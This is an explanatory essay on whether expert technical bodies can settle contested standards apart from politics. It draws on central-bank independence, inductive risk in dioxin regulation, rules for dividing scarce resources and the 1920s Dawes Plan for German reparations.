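# Can expert technical bodies settle contested standards apart from politics, and do such arrangements hold under stress?

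## What does it mean to take a decision out of politics?

Governments regularly hand disputed questions to unelected specialists. Central bankers set interest rates, marine biologists advise on how many fish a fleet may land, accountants write the rules by which a company reports a loss, and health economists judge whether a new drug is worth its price. Governments hope that people will accept an answer based on evidence when they would have fought the same answer from a minister. The practice is old, but much of its growth in Western Europe came in the 1980s and 1990s. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) describes how one country after another created independent regulators and made its central bank independent in that period. Since 2023, several governments have set up panels and institutes to do similar work for artificial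 intelligence, where the disputed numbers concern how large or capable a model may be before special duties apply.

An expert technical body is a committee, panel or agency whose members are chosen for their specialist knowledge and who advise on or decide questions of public policy. Delegation is the transfer of all or part of a decision from elected politicians or states to such a body. The body may produce a standard, a threshold or an allocation. A standard is a rule or measure for many parties to follow, whether or not they are legally required to. A threshold is a number above or below which a rule applies. An allocation divides a limited benefit or burden among parties with competing claims.

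### How much power the experts hold

Most expert bodies only advise. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, an intergovernmental science organisation, publishes figures each year for how much cod or herring European fleets can take. Ministers then set the catch limits and can set them higher than those figures.

Some bodies make proposals that take effect unless politicians reject them, whereas advice takes effect only if politicians act on it. When the United States closed surplus military bases after the Cold War, an independent commission drew up a single list. Once the president had approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list within a fixed period.

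A few bodies take binding decisions. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate, and the rate changes without a minister's approval.

"Binding" is a matter of degree, because somebody can nearly always undo the decision. Thatcher and Stone Sweet point out that reversing a constitutional court or an independent central bank often takes a constitutional amendment, whereas a parliament can reverse an ordinary regulator by passing a law, and in some cases a minister can do it by order. They call an expert body's room to act its "zone of discretion", meaning the powers politicians have handed over minus the controls they have kept. Neither quantity can be measured, but the definition is still useful because it takes both into account. A body with sweeping powers and a budget that ministers renew every year may have less room to act than a body with modest powers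 and its own income.

### Goal, number and case

When people say that a government has delegated "monetary policy" or "food safety", they are grouping together several separate tasks: setting a goal, choosing a number to represent it, and applying that number to each case.

British monetary policy clearly separates setting a goal, defining it as a number and applying that number. In the Bank of England Act 1998, Parliament set the goal of price stability and, subject to that, support for the government's economic policy. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, chooses the number. *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) confirmed it as 2 per cent inflation, measured by the twelve-month rise in consumer prices. The Act requires the Treasury to issue such a definition at least once a year, and the most recent is in HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025).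 The Monetary Policy Committee then applies the number month by month as the economy changes. Economists call this instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence, because the Bank chooses how to pursue the goal but has no say in what the goal is.

Few arrangements are so tidy. A food-safety agency that works out a tolerable daily dose of a chemical is choosing a number, and if the law requires only that food be "safe", the agency is also defining much of the goal. Many disputes about expert bodies are about which of these tasks the experts have taken on.

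### Why politicians give decisions away

Political scientists usually offer four reasons why people who compete hard for power would give some of it up. Most real cases involve more than one.

The most obvious reason to delegate a decision is technical complexity. Ministers lack both the knowledge to judge a drug trial or a bank's risk model and the time to acquire it. Vibert adds in *Independent agencies* that a specialised body can break a large problem into smaller ones, take them in order and keep its attention on them for years, which a minister with many other duties cannot do.

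Another reason to delegate a decision is to make a promise credible. A government may gain by promising low inflation, or fair treatment for private firms that build power stations, and gain again later by breaking its word. Investors foresee this and discount the promise. They are more likely to believe it if the decision belongs to someone who doesn't face election. Economists have worked out this argument formally for central banks. Governments can also use delegation against their rivals. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, describes it as a possible response to the fear that the next coalition will undo a policy.

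Politicians also delegate to escape blame. Someone has to refuse to fund an expensive drug or raise the price of water, and ministers often prefer to leave such decisions to others.

The remaining reason is that the parties distrust one another. The member states of the European Union wanted common market rules, but each suspected the others of cheating, so they gave monitoring and enforcement to bodies that none of them controlled. Thatcher and Stone Sweet classify this as commitment, alongside the promise of low inflation. It deserves separate treatment because here the parties are binding one another, and any of them may later decide that the enforcement body favours the other side.

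A government's motive for delegating affects what happens afterwards. Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that a government that delegates to make a promise believable cannot keep many controls over the body, since the controls would make the promise worthless. A government that wants technical help can keep as many as it likes. Their scheme is less useful for understanding governments that delegate to avoid blame. A government that wanted a scapegoat probably has little reason to defend the body once voters start blaming the government for having created it.

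### Where the politics goes

Depoliticisation is the usual word for moving a decision out of open political contest, in form or in fact. Most later writers start from the account that the British political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller gave in *Depoliticisation* (2006). In that account, politicians who depoliticise an issue put themselves at one remove from it and try to persuade the public that they are no longer responsible for it. They may create an agency, tie themselves to a rule such as a fixed exchange rate, or argue that global markets leave them no choice. Flinders and Buller thought "arena-shifting" the more accurate name, because the question of who gains and who loses remains as political as before, but people argue about it somewhere else.

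The dispute may move to the appointment of the chair, the wording of the mandate, the annual budget or a court. Thatcher and Stone Sweet observed that judicial review of agencies gives groups that lost in party politics a second chance, and that the professionals who staff and surround the agencies gain influence of their own. Two decades later, in an abstract posted as HKU Law's *Alec Stone Sweet et al on Reversing Delegation* (2023), Stone Sweet and colleagues wrote that elected officials had challenged the legitimacy of such bodies and had sometimes attempted "de-delegation", or taking the powers back.

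Landwehr and Wood (2018), in *Reconciling credibility and accountability*, argue that credibility belongs primarily to a decision, which earns it when the experts openly state the claims it depends on and successfully defend them against challenge. This departs from much of the older writing, which treats distance from politicians as the source of an expert body's credibility. A statute that excludes ministers from the decision cannot make fishermen believe the estimate of the cod stock.

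### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the independence an agency has in law, which researchers score from statutes that set how long its head serves, who appoints and can dismiss the head, where its money comes from, and whether a minister can overturn its decisions. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, define actual independence as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians and without regard to their preferences.

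Regulators' formal independence often differs from their independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared the two for 16 European regulators and found that formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in practice, a relationship too weak to distinguish from chance. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were freer than their statutes implied, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection but much less freedom in practice.

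Hanretty and Koop studied political interference in 87 agencies across 17 West European countries, using records for 321 chief executives. Nobody can observe interference directly on that scale, so they used two proxies, how quickly chief executives turned over and how often one left within six months of a change of government. Their cases include Greece, where the new government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator after the March 2004 election, and Portugal, where the government declined to reappoint the head of the competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities.

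In these data, formal independence does help, but modestly. A typical step up in legal protection (one standard deviation) raised actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale along which the agencies ranged from roughly −2 to +1.9. The strength of the rule of law in the country mattered far more. Hanretty and Koop report in a footnote that the raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. The effect of the statute appears only after controlling for the rule of law and the number of parties whose consent a government needs before it can act. The larger study therefore conflicts with the smaller one less than the headlines suggest. A good statute is worth having, but an outsider can infer very little from it about how free a given agency is. The stand-ins for actual independence also have a weakness, since a chief executive may last for many years by being obedient.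 Hanretty and Koop discuss this problem and found little sign of it among the longest-serving chief executives.

The companies an agency regulates can also put pressure on it. Gilardi and Maggetti include independence from the regulated industry in their concept of agency independence, and measure it by things such as how often staff move between the agency and the firms. An agency can be protected from ministers and still depend on the firms for information and future staff.

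### Stress

Hanretty and Koop measured independence over an agency's whole life, and they grant that this average may hide how much independence changes with events. Those events matter here because they can cause stress, which is anything that gives people more to lose by following experts. Stress comes in three kinds, which often occur together.

An economic shock makes the experts' decisions harder on some people, even when nobody has attacked the experts. Britain had a mild case in the spring of 2026. Inflation stood at 3.3 per cent in March, and the Bank of England expected it to return to that level in the third quarter because the Iran war had pushed up energy costs. Because inflation had missed the 2 per cent target, the governor and the Chancellor had to exchange public letters. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), repeated that the Monetary Policy Committee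 sets policy to meet the target.

A political attack targets the technical body itself, whether its members, its money, its powers or its claim to know better. Such an attack brought down the Greek board. The claim to know better may be the most vulnerable of these targets. The handbook chapter *Expertise and regulatory agencies* describes expertise as the reason such agencies exist, and populist politics challenges the idea that expertise can be neutral.

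Rapid technical change strains these arrangements less visibly. Drafters write a standard for the technology they know. When the technology changes, either the number stops tracking what people cared about or the body has to take on work that nobody delegated to it. Vibert describes something like this in British utility regulation, where the original job was to promote competition. New worries about the energy mix and cyber security, among other things, widened the job to include security of supply and the resilience of whole systems. Ministers thought, with some reason, that they had a legitimate view on those matters, and they became involved again.

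### What it means for an arrangement to hold

"Did it work?" is too loose a question to put to bodies as different as a central bank and a fisheries panel. An arrangement holds under stress if four things are true afterwards:

1. The body still exists, with its powers.
2. It still uses its method, and nobody has bent the method to produce a more convenient answer.
3. Governments and other parties follow its result.
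4. The losers still accept its authority, even while they complain about the outcome.

A body can pass on one count and fail on another. The Greek regulator outlived the removal of its board, so it passes on survival, but we can't tell from that alone whether anyone trusted its next rulings. Ministers may leave a scientific committee and its methods untouched for decades, yet set a higher number than it recommends every year. An override, in which politicians set aside or change an expert result without abolishing the body, is a failure on the third count only.

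The fourth is the hardest to observe. Losers still treat the body as the place to settle the matter if they sue or argue for a different figure through its procedures, but not if they stop supplying data, leave the agreement or campaign for abolition. Silence is ambiguous because people also keep quiet when they cannot leave. In the British case of 2026, the target and the committee clearly remained in place, but an exchange between a governor and a finance minister doesn't show how people with mortgages felt.

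An arrangement can also hold even when the body's technical judgment is wrong. The International Monetary Fund still exists, although Vibert notes that it failed to identify and warn of the 2008 financial crisis.

### The cases are not a random sample

Governments choose what to delegate, and this affects every comparison between expert bodies and ordinary politics. According to *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of the book of the same name, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, would delegate only where the goal is clear and can be monitored, where it has had steady support across parties and over time, and where politicians have trouble keeping a promise. A government that followed this advice would delegate questions on which people already agreed about the goal, and its expert bodies would have a good record partly because of that agreement.

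The bias can also run the other way. A minister looking for a scapegoat hands over the most unpopular question available, and a body set up for that reason starts with worse odds than average. Some bodies also exist largely because other countries already had them. Gilardi and Maggetti report that a country became more likely to create an independent regulator as the number of such regulators elsewhere grew.

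Need alone also fails to explain when countries delegated, since countries with similar problems did so at different times. West Germany had a largely independent central bank and a competition authority in the 1950s, while many of its neighbours waited until the late 1980s or the 1990s. Thatcher and Stone Sweet cite the political scientist Kathleen McNamara, who notes that Western European governments in the 1990s made their central banks independent when inflation was already very low. Low inflation in the following years is therefore weak evidence that the reform worked.

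## Can expertise alone fix a threshold or a fair share?

Toxicologists can estimate how many extra cancers a chemical will cause at a given dose, and economists can estimate what it would cost factories to emit less of it. Even perfect estimates would not settle how much cancer is too much, or which factory should cut its emissions most. Some philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century that more research will not settle such questions, because anyone who treats a finding as certain enough to act on has also judged how bad it would be to be wrong. If they are right, an expert body that sets a threshold is making a value judgment as well as applying its expertise.

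### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a panel must decide whether to restrict a chemical, and the evidence gives a probability p that the chemical is harmful. The panel could err by restricting a harmless chemical, which causes a loss C_false, or by leaving a harmful one on sale, which causes a loss C_miss. Both losses are measured relative to the correct decision.

If the panel restricts the chemical, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost of error is p × C_miss. A panel that wants to keep this cost as low as possible should act when

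p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This applies the Bayes criterion, under which the rational choice is the action with the highest expected value. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) pointed out that choosing between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. Here the ratio of C_miss to C_false is enough, so doubling both does not change the choice.

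Suppose two panels have the same evidence, with p at 0.3. One considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5 and it does not restrict the chemical. The other considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 0.1 and it restricts the chemical. Neither panel has misread a study or miscalculated, and a third panel of better toxicologists could not determine which was right.

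Part of the cost ratio is factual. Doctors can estimate how many people would fall ill, and economists can estimate how much a restriction would reduce output. But someone still has to decide how much money an avoided cancer is worth, and whether it matters that the people at risk of cancer are not the people who would lose the money. England's limit on what its health service will pay for new drugs, per extra year of healthy life, is one way to express that judgement as a number.

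Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its general form. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug did not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects.

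Rudner argued that values enter science when scientists accept a hypothesis. Because he considered this step part of the scientific method itself, opponents couldn't dismiss it as something that happens before the science starts or as a fault to correct. He found earlier arguments unconvincing because they relied on scientists' choice of problems and ordinary human biases, which opponents could dismiss in those ways.

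### Values inside the evidence

The formula assumes that everyone agrees on p. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value judgements help produce the evidence experts use to calculate p. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Hempel applied it to that final decision, but Douglas found it at every stage of the research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

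Researchers already make a trade-off when they choose how strict a test for statistical significance to use. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Researchers can reduce both errors by using more animals, but a two-year cancer study of only 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

Much of American dioxin regulation relied on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed the substance to rats and looked for tumours in the livers of the females. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) re-examined the slides in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. All three readings produced different counts. The seven could not agree on how to classify some of the abnormalities, so they voted, and a published account described four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after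 this re-reading.

Researchers normally hide from the pathologist which animals received the chemical, so that any bias affects treated and untreated animals alike. That was not fully possible here, because the higher doses caused liver damage that a pathologist could recognise under the microscope. Most of the borderline cases came from those doses. Calling every doubtful growth cancerous rather than harmless would make dioxin look more dangerous, and a pathologist could foresee how either choice would affect regulation.

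The three counts do not prove that anyone's values affected the result. Pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the change. Douglas's claim is about what a careful pathologist should do when the doubt is real and the consequences are foreseeable. Still, this is a problem for a government that wants a neutral number, because the counts it receives may already depend on how someone treated the doubtful cases.

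The gap was much wider when scientists interpreted the results. Rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in tumours, and some toxicologists concluded that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. They had a plausible mechanism. At the middle dose, eight of the nine livers with confirmed cancer also showed acute damage, so the cancer might have been caused by damage that small doses do not produce. Others replied that a study with 50 rats in each group cannot detect one extra cancer per hundred animals, a risk that would matter a great deal in a population of millions. The United States and other countries that assumed the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears allowed about a hundredth as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed a safe dose.

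Douglas did not claim that values matter everywhere. The consequences of an error hardly matter when there is almost no chance of making one, and in some fields, such as the physics of atom beams, it is hard to see how a mistake could hurt anyone outside the field.

### Questions that no experiment will settle

More research often helps, but there are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms and that science still cannot answer. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg called these questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972).

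His best-known example concerns radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the rate by half a per cent. That dose was close to the annual exposure regulators then considered acceptable for the public. Testing the prediction directly would take about eight billion mice at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

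Very rare accidents present the same difficulty. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the failure rates of the parts, but they cannot prove they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. Directly testing a probability of around one in ten million per reactor per year would require running something like a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

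Weinberg also applied the term to choices between fields of research, which depend on people's values rather than on missing facts. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, printed under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, accepted the idea but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The difference matters because a government can reasonably set a provisional limit and wait for the experts when an answer is a few years away. But when no answer is coming, the limit is in effect permanent, and calling it provisional hides who chose it.

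Weinberg thought that scientists had a duty to say where science ends, but admitted that they do it badly. He observed that in a bitter American dispute about low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisers to American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy as they work, rather than discovering it. Whatever they manage to label as science gains authority from the label. So a committee can extend its power by calling a question technical, and a minister who wants to avoid blame has reason to agree.

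### Three ways to divide 100 units

Some disputes about shares would remain even if nobody doubted the facts. Suppose that 100 units of something are available, whether money, fish or water, and that three parties have valid claims to 40, 60 and 100 units. The claims add up to 200, so the parties cannot all have what they are owed. At least three rules seem fair:

| Claim | Proportional shares | Equal awards | Equal losses |
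|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 60 | 30 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

The proportional rule gives everyone half of what they claimed. The equal-awards rule gives everyone the same amount, up to their claim. The equal-losses rule subtracts the same amount from each claim, here 33.3 units, but nobody can lose more than they claimed.

An accountant can compute every number in the table and check whether the claims are honest, but accounting offers no reason to prefer one column to another. The smallest claimant gets five times as much under equal awards as under equal losses, while the largest does best under equal losses. The party claiming 60 has little at stake because its share ranges only from 26.7 to 33.3. If the three voted, equal awards would win by two to one, and the largest claimant could fairly ask why a vote should settle what it is owed.

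Custom or law sometimes supplies an agreed norm for experts to apply. Bankruptcy courts, for example, usually pay creditors of the same rank in proportion to their claims, and the creditors know this before they lend. Weinberg described politics as the way societies allocate scarce resources when they have neither a market nor an agreed norm for dividing them.

The size of the shortage affects how much the choice of rule matters. With 180 units available instead of 100, the smallest claimant would receive 36 under the proportional rule, 40 under equal awards and 33.3 under equal losses, and might not think the difference worth disputing. With only 80 units, the figures become 16, 26.7 and zero. An allocation rule that nobody challenged in good years may therefore have made little difference in those years, and its long record of acceptance is poor evidence of how the parties will behave in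 a bad one.

### Could experts report only the odds?

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For example, a doctor might want a batch of polio vaccine for children while a vet wants it for pet monkeys, and the batch may contain live virus. If the scientist declares it safe, the standard may be too low for the children, and if the scientist rejects it, the standard may be too high for the monkeys. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't solve the problem, because the vet may then be denied vaccine that is safe enough for monkeys.

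The threshold formula shows why this is attractive. Say a scientist puts the chance of contamination at 5 per cent. A doctor and a vet can both rely on that estimate and still decide differently. The doctor thinks a contaminated dose is 999 times as bad as a wasted one, which gives a threshold of 0.001, and throws the batch away. The vet thinks it is four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.2, and uses the batch.

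Rudner had already objected to this argument. A scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and accepting it still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not "accept" statements about probability either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. In practice the objection often matters less than it appears to, because the doctor and the vet would do the same thing if the true figure were 4 or 6 per cent.

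The dioxin slides pose a more serious problem for Jeffrey. An official given a single risk estimate cannot see how the pathologists treated the doubtful tumours, and so cannot correct for it. The experts could report a separate estimate for each way of treating them, which works when there are only a few choices. Ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 estimates, and the experts would have to decide which ones to show the official. Sometimes there may be no defensible number to report. Jeffrey noted that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought that in many cases no probability could be justified.

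Jeffrey's examples also involve private users who can each decide for themselves, whereas a regulator normally sets one limit for everybody. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but uses the difference between private and public decisions to help defend his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Even so, Jeffrey's advice is useful for public decisions, because a panel that reports only a probability, such as 30 per cent, at least leaves an elected minister to judge how bad each mistake would be.

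### Separating the assessment of risk from its management

American regulators tried to turn a similar division of labour into a procedure. By the early 1980s they had fought over substances including saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and industry groups wanted a separate scientific body to judge the evidence. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

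The committee defined risk assessment as using facts to establish how exposure to a hazard affects health. It has up to four steps: finding out whether a substance causes a particular harm, how the harm varies with dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk management is deciding what to do about that risk, taking costs, engineering and politics into account.

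The committee wanted regulators to keep assessment and management clearly distinct in their reasoning and documents, but it advised against giving them to separate organisations. It thought the main problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, which separating the organisations would not change. It also expected a separate body to respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and it thought assessors and managers should talk to each other. The committee warned that even much better assessments would not end the controversy.

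The National Research Council recognised that risk assessment involves policy. Where the data run out, assessors must choose how to fill the gap, and the council coined the term "risk assessment policy" for the judgements involved. It proposed that agencies make these choices in advance, in published guidelines that all of them would follow. A guideline might specify which mathematical model to use when estimating the effect of a small dose from the effects of large ones. D. Warner North, a member of the committee behind the proposal, recalled in the council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee also wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making decisions, and to have outside scientists review them.

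Guidelines of this kind make an agency choose its model before anyone knows which company's product comes next. The agency then has less opportunity to pick the model that gives a convenient answer, and its critics can argue about the model once instead of in every case. Somebody must still choose the model, though, and for dioxin, different choices accompanied limits about 100 times apart. Douglas concluded in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), that nobody can call risk assessment value-free and that the regulatory process must change to allow for this. Her argument is a strong objection to citing the 1983 report as proof that facts and values can be cleanly separated. It is a much weaker objection to the report itself, because the report's committee had already admitted that assessments contain policy choices.

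EPA says in its history that it has built the report's principles into its practice ever since. The arrangement has not solved the problem of getting useful answers in time. Twenty-five years after the report, another National Research Council panel found that the agency's process was bogged down and the available data often did not match what officials needed to know, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008).

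### When the parties already share a goal

Defenders of expert bodies can accept all this and still say that it exaggerates how often values are in dispute. Many people who argue about a regulation want roughly the same thing and disagree about how to achieve it. Weinberg himself concluded that a decision must be political when there is no consensus on values, which leaves experts a large role when there is one.

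The formula shows that the parties do not need to agree exactly. Suppose a manufacturers' association would restrict a chemical if the probability of harm were above 0.5, and a patients' group would restrict it above 0.1. If the experts put the probability at 0.8, both groups want the restriction, and if they put it at 0.02, neither does. The difference in the groups' values matters only when the estimate falls between 0.1 and 0.5. Research that moves the estimate out of that range ends the dispute about whether to act, even if nobody's values change. The evidence on asbestos was clear by the time of the 1983 report. For many more chemicals, the committee wrote, the evidence was meagre and indirect, and those cases are the most likely to stay in the disputed range.

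Engineers can also end a dispute by making a stricter standard easy to meet. American rules originally let people living near a nuclear plant receive an average of up to 170 millirems a year, and scientists could not agree on whether that was safe. No one had run the experiment on eight billion mice that might have settled the question. But by 1972 manufacturers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of that limit or less, and regulators were lowering the standard accordingly. C_false in the formula had fallen so far that even people who thought the danger remote had little reason to resist a stricter limit.

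Shared goals can also help experts choose an allocation rule, but only if those goals favor the same rule. Suppose the three claimants agree that no one should profit by exaggerating. Under the proportional rule, the party owed 40 could claim 80 and raise its share from 20 to 33.3. Under equal awards it would get 33.3 either way, so an expert can recommend equal awards for a reason that everyone accepts. But suppose the claimants also agree that no one should profit by splitting in two. Under equal awards, the party claiming 100 could present itself as two parties claiming 50 each and collect 50 instead of 33.3. The proportional rule prevents this because the two halves would together receive the same 50 as the undivided party. Experts can show the claimants that their two aims conflict, but can't tell them which kind of cheating is worse.

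People may also agree on the word for a goal without agreeing on what it means. A committee told only to make shares "fair" has to choose the division rule itself, much like the food-safety agency whose law says only "safe". Even when people do agree, a shock may change their views. For example, a panel might restrict chemicals at a 0.1 probability of harm because the public regards missing a harmful chemical as nine times as bad as a false alarm. In a recession, the public may come to see a false alarm that closes a factory as twice as bad as it did before. The threshold that fits the public's view is then 2/11, or about 0.18. If a chemical's probability of harm is 0.15, the panel's old rule requires a restriction that the public no longer wants, even though the scientific evidence has not changed.

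## What happened when experts were asked to divide burdens and resources?

Governments have asked experts to divide war debts, army bases and fish, usually without first agreeing on a rule for dividing them. The experts' powers ranged from advising on catch limits to making binding decisions in the 1920s about how much German money could leave the country.

### Germany's reparations bill

In 1919 the Treaty of Versailles made Germany liable for war damage but named no sum. The Allies agreed on their own shares in July 1920 and set the total at 132 billion gold marks the following spring. Yee (2019), in *Reparations revisited*, breaks this figure into three series of bonds: 12 billion for war damage, 38 billion for the debts the Allies owed one another, and 82 billion that depended on a German recovery. Few officials expected to collect the 82 billion, so the realistic bill was 50 billion.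 According to Ritschl's *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933*, the rest was included to please parliaments and voters in Western Europe, and diplomats told the Germans so.

Historians still disagree about whether Germany could have paid 50 billion, which Ritschl calculates was about 99 per cent of its 1913 national product. Its other public debt brought the total to roughly 150 per cent, not far above what Britain and France carried in 1920. But Germany owed most of its debt to foreigners, and the Allies had already seized its overseas assets, so it had less to lose by defaulting. If Ritschl is right, the real limit was Germany's willingness to pay, not the capacity that a committee measured.

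Germany defaulted on its reparations in late 1922. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main coal district. Workers there went on strike, the German government printed money to support them, and inflation ran out of control. The occupation cost the Allies a good deal and brought in little. In November 1923 the Reparation Commission, the Allied body in charge of collecting the payments, agreed to try a committee of experts.

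### The Dawes Committee

The committee had ten members, two each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Belgium, and none from Germany. Its chairman, Charles Dawes, was a Chicago banker and former director of the American budget office. TIME reported that he opened the proceedings in Paris in January 1924 with the slogan "Strictly business and no politics". Apparently no uniformed soldiers were in the room.

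Yee's account shows that the members were chosen with care and were still influenced by their governments' aims. The US State Department kept Wall Street bankers off the committee for appearances' sake. The French and Belgians concentrated on the German railways, the British on a balanced budget and the Americans on a stable currency.

In its report, reproduced in *The Dawes Plan* (Dawes, 1924), the committee wrote that it had dealt with "the technical, not the political aspects" of the problem. It also said it could find no way to stabilise Germany's budget while Germany lacked economic control over part of its territory, so it assumed that "the fiscal and economic unity of the Reich" would be restored. Because foreign troops were running the Ruhr's mines and a customs barrier surrounded the district, this assumption amounted to a political demand.

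Yee argues from the papers of the committee's economic advisers that they acted deliberately. Edwin Kemmerer of Princeton and Arthur Young of the State Department expected France to refuse any open call for withdrawal, so they tried to design financial reforms that would remove the reason for the occupation. Withdrawing the soldiers was a separate matter, and Jacobson (2018), in *Dawes Plan*, notes that Dawes himself was willing to let them stay as a means of pressure. The experts had made a bargain easier to reach, but heads of government had to settle the question of the troops themselves, at a conference in London in August 1924. Édouard Herriot, the new French premier, agreed there to withdraw the troops within a year and not to impose sanctions alone again.

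### What the plan fixed and what it left open

The committee set a schedule of annual payments, starting at 1 billion gold marks in 1924–25 and rising to 2.5 billion in 1928–29. Jacobson puts these payments at 1.8 to 3.2 per cent of German national income. The money would come from taxes, the railways and 5 billion marks of bonds charged to German industry. An index of prosperity would determine later increases, so nobody would have to negotiate them.

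The committee proposed the principle that German taxpayers should bear a burden at least as heavy as that of Allied taxpayers, since the Allies were also rebuilding regions that the war had devastated. It claimed that no German had rejected this principle "when it has been squarely put to him". The principle was a reasonable norm for setting an annual payment, but it gave no basis for deciding how many years Germany should go on paying.

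The committee left that question alone. It changed only the rate of payment and kept the 1921 total and the creditors' shares. Jacobson explains why both sides could accept this. The creditors avoided having Germany's capacity estimated just after a financial collapse, when the estimate would have been low. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, regarded the plan as provisional and expected a fresh examination by 1928. So did Owen Young, the American industrialist who did much of the committee's negotiating. He did not think Germany could transfer the full 2.5 billion abroad and expected the plan to become unworkable when that payment fell due.

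### The Transfer Committee

Earlier estimates of what Germany could pay had often confused raising marks through taxes with exchanging them for foreign currency to pay countries such as France. A large enough sale of marks drives down their value. The Dawes Committee separated the two steps. Germany met its obligation by paying marks into an account at its central bank, the Reichsbank, and a new Transfer Committee decided how much of the money could safely go abroad.

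The Transfer Committee consisted of S. Parker Gilbert, an American lawyer who served as Agent General, and one member each from the United States, France, Britain, Italy and Belgium. A note to the State Department's *Agreement between the Allied Governments and the German Government* (1924) defines the committee's task as securing the largest transfers possible without making the currency unstable. If a transfer threatened the mark, the committee could leave the money in Germany, where up to 5 billion marks could accumulate.

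The governments foresaw that the committee might split, so they gave its chairman a casting vote on most questions. The exception was the accusation most likely to start another crisis, that Germany was manipulating the exchange rate to escape payment. If the committee divided equally on that, an independent financial expert would decide. Once the account was full, outvoted members could also appeal within eight days to three outside experts under an American chairman.

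Ritschl's argument centres on a side effect of this design. The Reichsbank had to supply foreign currency for reparations only after private lenders had received theirs. Suppose Germany earned 3 billion marks of foreign currency in a year and owed 2.5 billion in reparations. If interest on foreign loans took 0.5 billion, the committee could transfer the whole 2.5 billion. If interest took 1.5 billion, only 1.5 billion was left for reparations. Beyond the first 0.5 billion, each extra mark of interest displaced a mark of reparations, so Germany could borrow more at almost no cost to itself. Lenders were willing to lend because they were paid first.

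Ritschl cites an internal German foreign ministry memorandum that made exactly this calculation. Berlin gave foreign loans tax privileges and frustrated the Reichsbank's attempts to limit borrowing by cities and states, which spent much of the money on housing, stadiums and railways. The balance of payments shows what followed (in billions of marks):

| Year | Reparations | Interest on foreign debt | Current account |
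|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 1.06 | 0.01 | −3.05 |
| 1926 | 1.19 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| 1927 | 1.58 | 0.35 | −4.24 |
| 1928 | 1.99 | 0.56 | −3.19 |
| 1929 | 2.34 | 0.80 | −2.47 |
| 1930 | 1.71 | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| 1931 | 0.99 | 1.20 | +1.04 |
| 1932 | 0.16 | 0.90 | +0.26 |

From 1925 to 1929 Germany paid about 8.2 billion marks in reparations and ran current-account deficits of about 13 billion. In effect, foreigners, mostly Americans, lent Germany more than it paid in reparations. Britain and France used their receipts to service their war debts to the United States.

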